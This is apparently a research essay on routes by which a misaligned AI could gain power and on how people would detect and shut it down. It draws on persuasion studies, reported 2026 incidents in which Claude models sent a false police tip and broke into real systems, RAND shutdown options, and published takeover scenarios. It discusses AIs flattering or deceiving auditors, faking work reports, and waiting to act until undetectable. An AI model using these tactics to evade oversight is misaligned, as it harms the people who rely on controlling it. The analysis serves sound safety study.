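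This would help an AI that wants followers, because it could look for people who already half agree with it instead of converting opponents. But renting a server for a rogue AI costs far more and is much riskier than signing a petition, which takes a minute. No experiment has tested how many people an AI could lead from one to the other.

### Advice to people in power

Some decision-makers already consult chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion, and was criticised for it. This use isn't sinister, but an AI that advises a prime minister doesn't have to compete for attention, which is the hardest part of persuading the public.

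A misaligned AI could also easily make users like it through *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again.

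Flattery alone would not give an AI control, because it strengthens the views people already hold. A sycophantic AI adviser would encourage a minister who wanted to restrict AI. To gain anything, the AI would have to use the trust it had built to get the minister to take advice that the minister would otherwise not have followed. If it did so rarely and on technical matters, such as which of two safety tests to require, the minister might never find out.

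We don't know how well this would work, since nobody has run a persuasion experiment on ministers or chief executives. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so knowledge seems to help people resist only a little. When limited to short messages, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. This suggests that an AI writing one-page briefings for a minister would be about as persuasive as a very good human adviser. Such advisers have sometimes had a great deal of power, and one AI model could advise hundreds of ministers at once.

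Hackenburg and colleagues point to another group of targets, the people whose job is to check AI systems. In their experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up. Auditors are presumably more careful than paid volunteers, and they can examine a system's records as well as its explanations. An auditor who relies on the explanations would be poorly placed to spot false ones.

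### What holds influence back

The main limit on mass persuasion is attention. A model can write a million messages in an afternoon, but it can't make anyone read them, and people who like reading about politics tend to have firm opinions already. Better models have not removed this limit. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than such ads, but a survey company still had to supply their audience.

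An AI's influence also depends on trust, which it can lose quickly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. An AI that pushed one cause for long would probably get a reputation for bias. It could start again under a new name, but would then lose whatever trust it had built up.

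Platforms can also remove accounts, as OpenAI and Reddit did. Even a rogue AI running on its own computers would need accounts on the platforms its audience used. A larger and more coordinated network of personas would leave more clues for anyone looking for it.

Public opinion in the United States is already unfavourable to AI. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds this in each. It includes a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

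This hostility may do little to protect people from an AI's arguments on other subjects. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive. Hostility matters more when an AI argues for something that would benefit AIs, such as legal rights or lighter regulation. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. An AI could also exploit the hostility, for example by encouraging the public to demand that a rival's model be shut down.

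### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some researchers doubt that AI will ever become vastly more persuasive than people, and Karnofsky thinks persuasion is overrated as a route to power. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard limits to how far anyone can persuade a human. The results so far are consistent with this. The best ordinary model in their 2025 experiments moved people by about 12 points, and the models in the later contest with experts moved them by about 14, even though the debaters had picked issues they expected to be easy to argue. The issues and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that persuasion is improving as quickly as software ability. Over roughly the same period, the length of software task that models could complete doubled several times.

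But even if an AI has only a limited effect on people on average, it could have a much larger effect on the most susceptible. If it talks to a million people and one in ten thousand becomes devoted to it, it has a hundred followers, yet a survey of the million would show no noticeable change. An AI that needs a hundred helpers, and can use any hundred, could therefore find them even if nearly everyone ignores it.

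Decision-makers are different because the AI can't choose them for their susceptibility. How much protection this gives depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose nine people oversee a suspect system, and an AI has a one-in-ten chance of winning over each of them. The AI has a 61 per cent chance of success if any one of the nine can keep the system running, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance if it needs a majority of five. These figures assume that the nine decide independently. If they all rely on the same AI for their briefings, its chance of winning a majority could be much closer to one in ten.

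## Detection, attribution and shutdown

The nine overseers in that example already suspect the system. In most cases, people would first have to notice that something was wrong, then work out that an AI had caused it, decide what to do, and do it. An AI can use stolen access or a hidden income only until people act, so every route to power has to succeed before then. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people respond.

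### Noticing

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

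Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says Anthropic dates this a day later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to a spam folder, and no detective saw it.

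It was harmless, so nobody had a reason to complain, which probably helps to explain the delay. The same would be true of much of what a misaligned AI might do early on. A company may never find out that somebody else's program is running on its spare server, whereas it would call for help the same day if it lost its files.

The murder tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data it should have paid for, or got around limits on its web access. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Anthropic thinks the tip was meant only as example content. The delays show how long a company can take to notice what its own model has done, though none of these cases looks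 much like a bid for power.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August, about seven months after it happened, because it was collecting records to share with METR, an outside organisation.

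Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so a company with this many agents has little choice but to let AI read the logs. The company then has to trust a model to report on similar models. The search found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring to the extent that the logs were complete and Claude was honest and competent in reviewing them.

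A company can notice a problem much faster when it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor could cut the delay in noticing behaviour it recognises from months to seconds, but it works only on systems that Anthropic runs. In October Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

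METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

### Identifying the cause

The Philadelphia police could hardly have worked out on their own that an AI had written the tip, which came with no name or contact details. Anthropic could tell immediately because it had a record of everything the model did. Nobody would be keeping such a record of a rogue AI running on rented or stolen computers, so investigators would have to work from the traces it left, as they do with human hackers.

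How long that takes varies a great deal.

| Attack | Time before anyone noticed | Time from then until the US government publicly named a culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Noticed when computers stopped working | 25 days |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Same day | 7 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | 4 months, though officials called it probably Russian within weeks |
| Bybit, 2025 | Same day | 5 days |

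WannaCry was obvious because it locked computers around the world and demanded payment, whereas the SolarWinds intruders were spying and wanted to stay hidden. The figures in the last column overstate how long attribution took, because a government may know who is responsible for months before it says so. But they suggest that RAND was generous in telling its players who was responsible after a week of game time.

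Investigators often identify attackers by tools, servers or cryptocurrency accounts that they have seen before. A new rogue AI would have no such history. Investigators would also have to show that no person was directing it, which is harder than showing that a particular person was. An AI agent may leave the same traces on a victim's computers whether it is working for a criminal or for itself. If investigators traced the payments for a server to the person who rented it, they might reasonably take that person for the culprit, even if he or she was only a hired helper.

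Identifying the model responsible does not explain why it acted. Anthropic had full transcripts of the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July, but did not publish its assessment of Claude's motives until 41 days later. It says its view of the October cases "may change with further analysis". The reason matters because it determines how much to shut down. If a badly configured test caused the problem, fixing the configuration may be enough, but if the model has dangerous goals, every copy of it is suspect, including those running in hospitals and banks.

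### Deciding

By late 2026, the clearest duty governments had placed on AI companies was to report serious incidents. Under a California law that took effect in January, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

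These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days had passed by then, so even a rule requiring immediate notice would have saved only nine days. The tip also probably would not have counted as serious enough to report.

A government that receives a report still has to decide what to do next. American law lets the president take over or close communications networks during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested whether that power covers an attack by software not backed by any country, and a president would want legal advice before using it that way. The officials in RAND's European exercises had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis.

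*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one of emergency planning. A plan could settle in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, what evidence they need, and which companies they have to call. It could also give those people a way to communicate if the telephone network is unsafe. Officials would still have to judge whether a particular alarm is real, but they would have fewer other things to argue about during the emergency.

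AI companies have also started planning for a worst case, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says that the plans include scenarios of a runaway AI. Planning for public anger is sensible for a company, but it does nothing to stop such an AI sooner.

Officials have an understandable reason to wait. Someone who shuts down a region's data centres over a false alarm will be blamed for the obvious harm, but it is much harder to blame anyone in particular for spending another week gathering evidence. How much a week's delay matters depends on how fast the AI is growing. If its resources double every *d* days and the response takes *T* days, it will end up with 2^(*T*/*d*) times what it started with.

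| Total response time | Doubling every week | Doubling every month | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
| 30 days | 20 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 81 days | 3,000 times | 6.5 times | 1.6 times |

Nobody knows which column is realistic. An AI that funds itself from its earnings would soon face the limits on income and chips described earlier, so it could not keep doubling every week for long. Even the Philadelphia delay would matter fairly little against an AI in the last column, but in the first column it would probably defeat any plan that depended on catching the AI while it was small.

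### Acting

Shutdown can be the fastest stage if the people responding control the computers. The police say that Anthropic shut down the automated test behind the false tip on the same day the company found it. A cloud provider can end a customer's contract, and a power company can disconnect a data centre. These measures work best early, when the AI is in a few known places. Once it is running on machines that belong to thousands of owners in dozens of countries, each owner has to agree to shut it down or be forced to.

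*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what options might remain once an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it would do | Side effects | Vermeer's judgement |
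|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs | Widespread loss of power and communications; risk of nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Shutting down the global internet | Stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Severe disruption to industry, finance, public safety and the armed forces | Very hard to do, unlikely to be complete, and would not remove the AI |
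| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or delete it | Take computing power from it, or remove it from infected machines | The tools might cause damage or escape control themselves | More likely to work than the others, but highly speculative |

Vermeer estimates that the nuclear option would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would partly shield the computers inside them, and nobody could know how well without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and launch their own weapons. Even if they didn't, people would lose much of the equipment they needed to deal with whatever was left of the AI.

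An internet shutdown would be less destructive but might not work. The internet has many alternative routes, and Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of it fast enough to matter. Doing so would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Disabling the systems that direct traffic might be more feasible, but a capable AI might manage without them. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without using the internet to coordinate.

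The third option comes in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the AI was using and compete with it for computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent, but the more independence it had, the greater the risk that people would lose control of it too. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would probably have to use whatever computing power it could get from scattered machines.

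Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and coordinating in advance. The first conclusion is convincing for the case he examines, which is close to the worst possible one. He leaves out cutting power to particular data centres and isolating networks because those measures are local, though he says authorities may have to rely on coordinated local action. He also assumes that the AI might survive without human maintainers, which no AI could do for long with the robots of 2026. The study gives a strong reason to act before an AI has spread, but it does not show that acting early would fail.

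### Removing a rogue AI and containing it

People who discuss whether a rogue AI could be shut down often seem to disagree more than they do. One side holds that an AI of roughly human ability could be very hard to get rid of, because it could keep copies in many places and investigators would have to find them all. If it had 200 hidden copies and investigators had a 99 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding every copy would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. METR took the difficulty of a shutdown seriously when it found no decisive barrier to rogue agents becoming numerous.

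The other side holds that such an AI could be cut off from most of the world's chips and would fall behind, even if some copies were never found. Large data centres have few owners, who could search their own machines and refuse suspicious customers. The AI might still have some gaming computers and a few rented servers, but other people would keep buying better chips and training better models.

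A rogue AI could fall behind quickly. If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimated, an AI with a fixed stock of chips would have 22 per cent of its original share after one year and 5 per cent after two. If time horizons doubled every four months, a model that matched the best but didn't improve for a year would then handle tasks only an eighth as long as the best models could. It could try to train a better successor, but training would take far more chips than running does, and it would have to make sure the successor shared its goals.

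Both sides can be right, since neither removal nor containment guarantees the other. The computer worm Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008. Within months, a group of companies and internet authorities had blocked most of the addresses it relied on for instructions, and it never did the damage many people had feared. Hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected about ten years later. Unlike Conficker, a rogue AI might work out a way round such a block, so the comparison is better evidence that removal is hard than that containment is easy.

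How much harm a contained AI could do remains in dispute. A few hundred copies with the skills of human professionals would be something like a criminal organisation that the police can't quite eliminate, which is a serious and lasting problem but has never led to a world takeover. If the AI were much more able than any human, or could get hold of a weapon, a small number of copies might be enough to take over. A government could also end the AI's isolation by giving it chips and protection.

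Two things could keep a contained AI from falling behind. Developers let anyone download some capable models, so the AI could use newer systems trained by others, though it might not trust them. Governments might also respond to the crisis by halting AI development everywhere. A halt could prevent a second rogue AI from appearing but, like the shutdown in the Washington game, it would remove the first one's rivals. The best policy after an escape may therefore depend on whether officials worry more about the escaped AI or a second one.

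### Warning shots

People may get to practise before they face a rogue AI that could take over. A *warning shot* is an early, containable incident that shows people a danger before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith treats warning shots as part of a wider pattern of corrective feedback, in which people notice that their AI systems misbehave, find out why and fix the cause. His fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, can be true only if this correction fails.

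The events of 2026 show the process partly working. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found similar incidents. The search for more of them eventually uncovered the Philadelphia tip. By October, Anthropic had a new monitor and had cut its tests off from the live internet. OpenAI's accident had made Anthropic safer, and nobody had been seriously hurt.

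Anthropic's correction was also narrow at first. Its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a government website, and Novaknown reports that they submitted 19 of them in August, after Anthropic had publicly disclosed its first three break-ins. Anthropic had begun by reviewing its security tests and left those it considered lower-risk until last. That order was reasonable, but it meant the company first looked for the kind of failure it had just seen.

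A warning can fail even when everyone hears it, because developers may not know how to fix the problem. They can train a model to stop submitting forms without changing whatever made it work around its instructions. If they train it against every misdeed they detect, it may learn to behave well or it may learn to avoid detection, and they can't tell which as long as it goes undetected. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic considers alignment training insufficient on its own, at least in the short term.

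People may also take a warning less seriously when the incident has an ordinary explanation. A setup mistake connected Claude to the internet, and the murder tip was apparently example text that ended up in a real form. These explanations are probably correct, but an early incident involving a dangerous model would probably have an ordinary explanation too, because accidents and bad goals can occur together. People who have seen many harmless incidents may pay less attention to the next one.

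Competition gives companies a reason to choose the smallest fix that lets them carry on. A pause hurts the company that makes it, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. No team in Intelligence Rising accepted the facilitator's offer to wait. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. At present the public mostly learns of these incidents when a company chooses to report them, and companies that monitor less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

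The most capable misaligned AI might give no warning. An AI that understood its situation would see that if it tried and failed, it would lose its freedom and put people on guard, so it would have reason to wait until it was likely to win. The systems that people catch are therefore more likely to be careless or impatient ones. A year with few incidents is hard to interpret, because the models might be safe or might have become better at judging when to act. But a less patient misaligned system may act first and alert people to the danger.

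## How the written scenarios combine the routes

In almost all the published takeover scenarios, the AI uses more than one route to power. The scenarios differ a good deal in how quickly it moves. In the best known, it does nothing alarming until people depend on it, while in others it tries to take over within days.

### The scenarios

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes starts by estimating how many AIs there could be. He assumes that AI first matches people at remote work in about 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year.

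Both figures are adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies, but he also assumes that training takes less computing power, which lowers the number by more. If training took as much computing power as he assumes but each copy needed ten times as much to run, there would be about 30 million copies.

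In Karnofsky's main story, companies create this population of AIs themselves because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well while they spread through businesses, robots and armed forces. Before turning on people, they need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where nobody can easily shut them down. Human allies might buy it for them, or the AIs might use a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. In a second version, people keep the number of AIs small. A single AI that broke into a few servers could then multiply quickly, because it could rent plenty of computing power and few other AIs would be competing for it.

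In four short scenarios, a computer scientist imagines an AI system in 2030 that is better than any human at hacking and persuasion. In the first, a user leaves it collecting facts about physics for several weeks. Collecting information becomes its overriding goal, so it breaks into computers to run thousands of copies of itself, then disrupts power and communications to stop people from shutting it down. The author leaves the outcome open. In the second, competing firms let AIs make their business decisions and push them to be ruthless. One AI develops cheap household robots, sells hundreds of millions of them and then uses them as an army. The other two scenarios are disasters in which no AI sets out to rule. In one, a government's cyberweapon spreads out of control, and in the other, terrorists engineer a virus.

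In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 does most of its developer's research and runs its computer security. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals, then manages a huge factory-building programme. It also makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. Another AI later replaces them both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

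The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of *AI 2027* by a different writer, departs from the original story in mid-2026, when a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download. Many of the rogue AIs start with money and instructions from the people who set them loose. In November 2026, 70 per cent of the rogue AIs only try to earn money, 20 per cent conduct cyberwarfare and 3 per cent want to cause destruction. Their number then grows tenfold, to about a million by early 2027. The rogue AIs do not take over, and the story ends with two rival blocs of countries at peace under a treaty enforced by superintelligent AI.

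In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 has several strong rivals. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. After the American government shuts it down, it publishes itself online and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start using it. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, so they negotiate with the Americans' AI and settle for three-quarters of outer space.

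| Scenario | What the AI starts with | Main routes | Step that carries the story | Technology beyond today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Hundreds of millions of copies, run by companies | Money, human allies, hacking | Getting a base that people can't shut down | Human-level AI, later new weapons |
| Fact-collecting AI | One user's request | Hacking | Disabling infrastructure before people respond | Superhuman hacking |
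| Ruthless business AI | Control of a company's decisions | Money, persuasion, robots | Selling robots to most households | Cheap, capable robots with hidden weapons |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Its developer's research and security | Influence, then industry | Officials come to rely on its advice | Superintelligence, then new robots and weapons |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | A downloadable model, often with some money | Paid work, crime, rented computing power | Growing before governments respond | Little at first, superintelligence later |
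| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Its developer's research and security | Influence over governments, hacking | Governments choose to run it | Superhuman AI, later new chips |

Several of these stories rely on existing technology for longer than their endings suggest. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nearly all the futuristic robots and weapons appear in 2028 or later. The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. By then the AI has gained its position through office politics, lobbying and good advice. The *AI 2027* team thinks the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

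That is probably true of persuasion, but not of ability in general. Officials would not put someone with a typical lobbyist's abilities in charge of weapons development. In the story, they rely on the AI because its research and advice are far better than any human's, and no such system exists yet. Factories are also built very fast in the story. By the end of 2028 they make a million robots a month, about 15 times the rate at which the industry's federation expects companies to install industrial robots in 2029.

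### How one route helps another

In the race ending, officials talk to the AI for hours every day to get their work done. This gives it the attention that mass persuasion usually lacks and that a propaganda campaign would have to pay for.

Influence can in turn make other routes easier. Karnofsky's hidden AIs keep their access to a company's servers by sending their owners convincing reports of work they haven't done. Money is more useful to an AI when a human ally can sign a lease for it. In the race ending, governments waive planning rules for the AI's factories, investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there to work for high pay. The AI directs these workers through phones and smart glasses, so it has labor before it has enough robots.

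One route can also create demand for another. In the competing-AI scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps criminal gangs. Some governments then use Agent-4 to fight the crime, so it gains access to their police and cyberdefence systems without having to break in.

No combination removes every bottleneck, since chip plants would still take years to build and people would still have to maintain the equipment.

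Using several routes also gives people more chances to notice the AI. Suppose each route has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it each month, independently of the others. The chance that it stays hidden is then 0.95^(r × m), where r is the number of routes and m is the number of months.

| Plan | Months needed | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 12 | 54% |
| Three routes, no faster | 12 | 16% |
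| Three routes, twice as fast | 6 | 40% |
| Three routes, three times as fast | 4 | 54% |
| Three routes, six times as fast | 2 | 74% |

If the AI cares only about secrecy, using three routes is worthwhile only if it makes the plan more than three times as fast. It could do so if each route removes another's main bottleneck, but not if the slowest step is construction, which takes the same time however many routes the AI uses.

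People who discover the AI may not try to stop it, although the table assumes they will. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a cloud company notices suspiciously large purchases paid for in cryptocurrency and realises that a very capable AI may be renting its computers. Instead of telling the authorities, someone at the company copies the AI and sells access to it. The episode is invented, but the incentive is realistic because reporting a customer costs a company money. If the AI's other partners also profit from it, discovery may not lead to a shutdown.

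### Sudden and slow takeovers

A sudden takeover depends on the AI thinking and acting faster than people can organise. In the fact-collecting scenario, thousands of copies together do 50 years' worth of thinking in a week, but each copy still has only that week. They could search for thousands of software flaws at once, but they could not rush through a plan in which each step depends on the result of the last. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story about a similarly abrupt takeover, opens with a section headed "1 Second". The story uses only known kinds of machine learning, but in it, making the systems larger causes a sudden jump in ability.

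A sudden attempt, such as one that cuts off electricity, also alerts everyone that something is wrong, and the AI has to make an untested plan work before people restore control. A sudden takeover therefore seems plausible only if the AI is much more capable than its opponents and can survive without them.

A slow takeover avoids most of these problems. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says that in many ways the best strategy for a misaligned AI is to "do absolutely nothing". The AI would be as helpful and honest as possible, and people would keep giving it more responsibility and building more capable versions. By the time it did anything wrong, it would be writing everyone's code and running much of the economy.

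The AI in the race ending reasons similarly. It thinks it might be able to launch a coup at the end of 2027 but decides not to, because people could probably still unplug it. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

Waiting is still risky for the AI, since a successor may not share its goals. Agent-4, the most patient AI in these stories, avoids this risk by working out how to control its successor's goals, which its human developers had failed to do. It still survives partly by luck, because the researchers find evidence against it and one changed vote would have left the committee tied.

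A safe AI and a patient misaligned one would behave the same way for years, so good behaviour is no evidence of which kind an AI is. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine the AI's internal workings or test it in situations where it thought it could take power. Karnofsky doubts that signs of deception inside a model would convince many people if the model had never done anything wrong.

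### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, and reported that some employees there think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want AI to take over life-critical decisions. He has also said, however, that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

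Supporters of handing over some decisions compare it to driverless cars. They argue that if a car is statistically safer than a human driver, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, objected to any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

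Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should have more freedom in many tasks, such as driving or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their own products any different. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

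In the slow scenarios, people never decide to let AI govern, and no one in the dispute proposed letting a misaligned AI rule. People let AI write code, then check the code, then recommend budgets and weapons. The distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but each of these decisions looks like one about a task. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the AI still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

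As with a company that hands over its budget, the important question is whether people could still manage without the AI. That question applies to all the AI companies, whatever their leaders say about human control. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic in September 2026. That figure gives some idea of how much work people would have to take back if they stopped trusting Claude, though it doesn't mean that Claude governs the company.

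### How much a story can show

A story tends to feel more convincing as its author adds details, but each new detail makes it less likely to come true as written. If a takeover needs ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones succeed, the whole plan has only about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding.

The writers mostly accept this. None of the four short scenarios is presented as likely on its own, and each comes with an estimated 3 to 20 per cent chance that something like it is possible. The usual reply is to add up all the ways a takeover could happen. If twenty stories each have a 1 per cent chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 20 per cent.

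This reply works only if the writers estimate each story's chance correctly, and a single mistake could affect all of them. If robots turn out to be much harder to build than everyone expects, every story that needs an army of robots becomes less likely. The existing scenarios also have a lot in common, but two of them are variations on *AI 2027*, so their similarities are not independent evidence. The writer of the competing-AI scenario tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and settled on one close to an ending in *AI 2027*. He could not tell whether this showed something about the world or a lack of imagination.

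Experts can check the details of a scenario, which they can't do with a bare claim that a very intelligent AI would find a way. Engineers consulted about the four scenarios thought that running a large AI on a network of hijacked home computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient than using specialised chips. Two biologists thought the engineered-virus story was probably infeasible as written, but considered less extreme versions more plausible. After looking into the details, the scenarios' author moderately lowered their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

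### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these stories confuse intelligence with power. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, that will change industries gradually. In their view, humans became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system has power only if people and institutions make choices that give it that power.

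AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years, AI will probably start improving itself in a loop, and will become so capable that today's judgements about its limits will no longer matter. This reply will persuade only people who already expect such a loop, and it doesn't explain how an AI in a data centre would get control of a factory.

The slow scenarios are a better reply to Kapoor because they also assume that people have to make the choices. In the race ending, a committee keeps the AI running, generals have it design weapons, and governments waive rules for its factories. The remaining disagreement is about whether people would make these choices, and how quickly. If companies and governments take decades to adopt AI, they will have time to notice problems and change course. If competition makes them adopt it within two or three years,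 making each choice themselves may not protect them.

### Whether other AIs would defend people

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the biological attack in the race ending would kill nearly everyone if both sides had very capable AI. He also thinks individuals need their own AI that is loyal to them.

In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that people in the race ending never learn how to make AI loyal. If that is right, giving everyone an AI would only produce more disloyal AIs. Karnofsky similarly argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power among AIs helps people only if some of the AIs are on their side, and that it fails if the AIs work together against them.

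Much therefore depends on whether different companies' models would share the same flaw. Suppose there are five leading models, each with a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 3 per cent. If all the companies use the same flawed training method, that chance could be close to 50 per cent. Companies copy one another's methods, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

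A loyal AI might be at a disadvantage against a misaligned one. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a loyal AI called Elara-3 has to obey the law and ask permission before taking drastic action, while the misaligned Agent-4 can lie and break rules. But Elara-3 is telling the truth about its goals, and people give it far more computing power once they believe it. These advantages are enough to prevent a takeover, though not to defeat Agent-4 outright. This result depends on the writer's assumptions, including that one company works out how to make AI loyal. The writer says they are more optimistic about that than the rest of the team.

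### Karnofsky's later ranking

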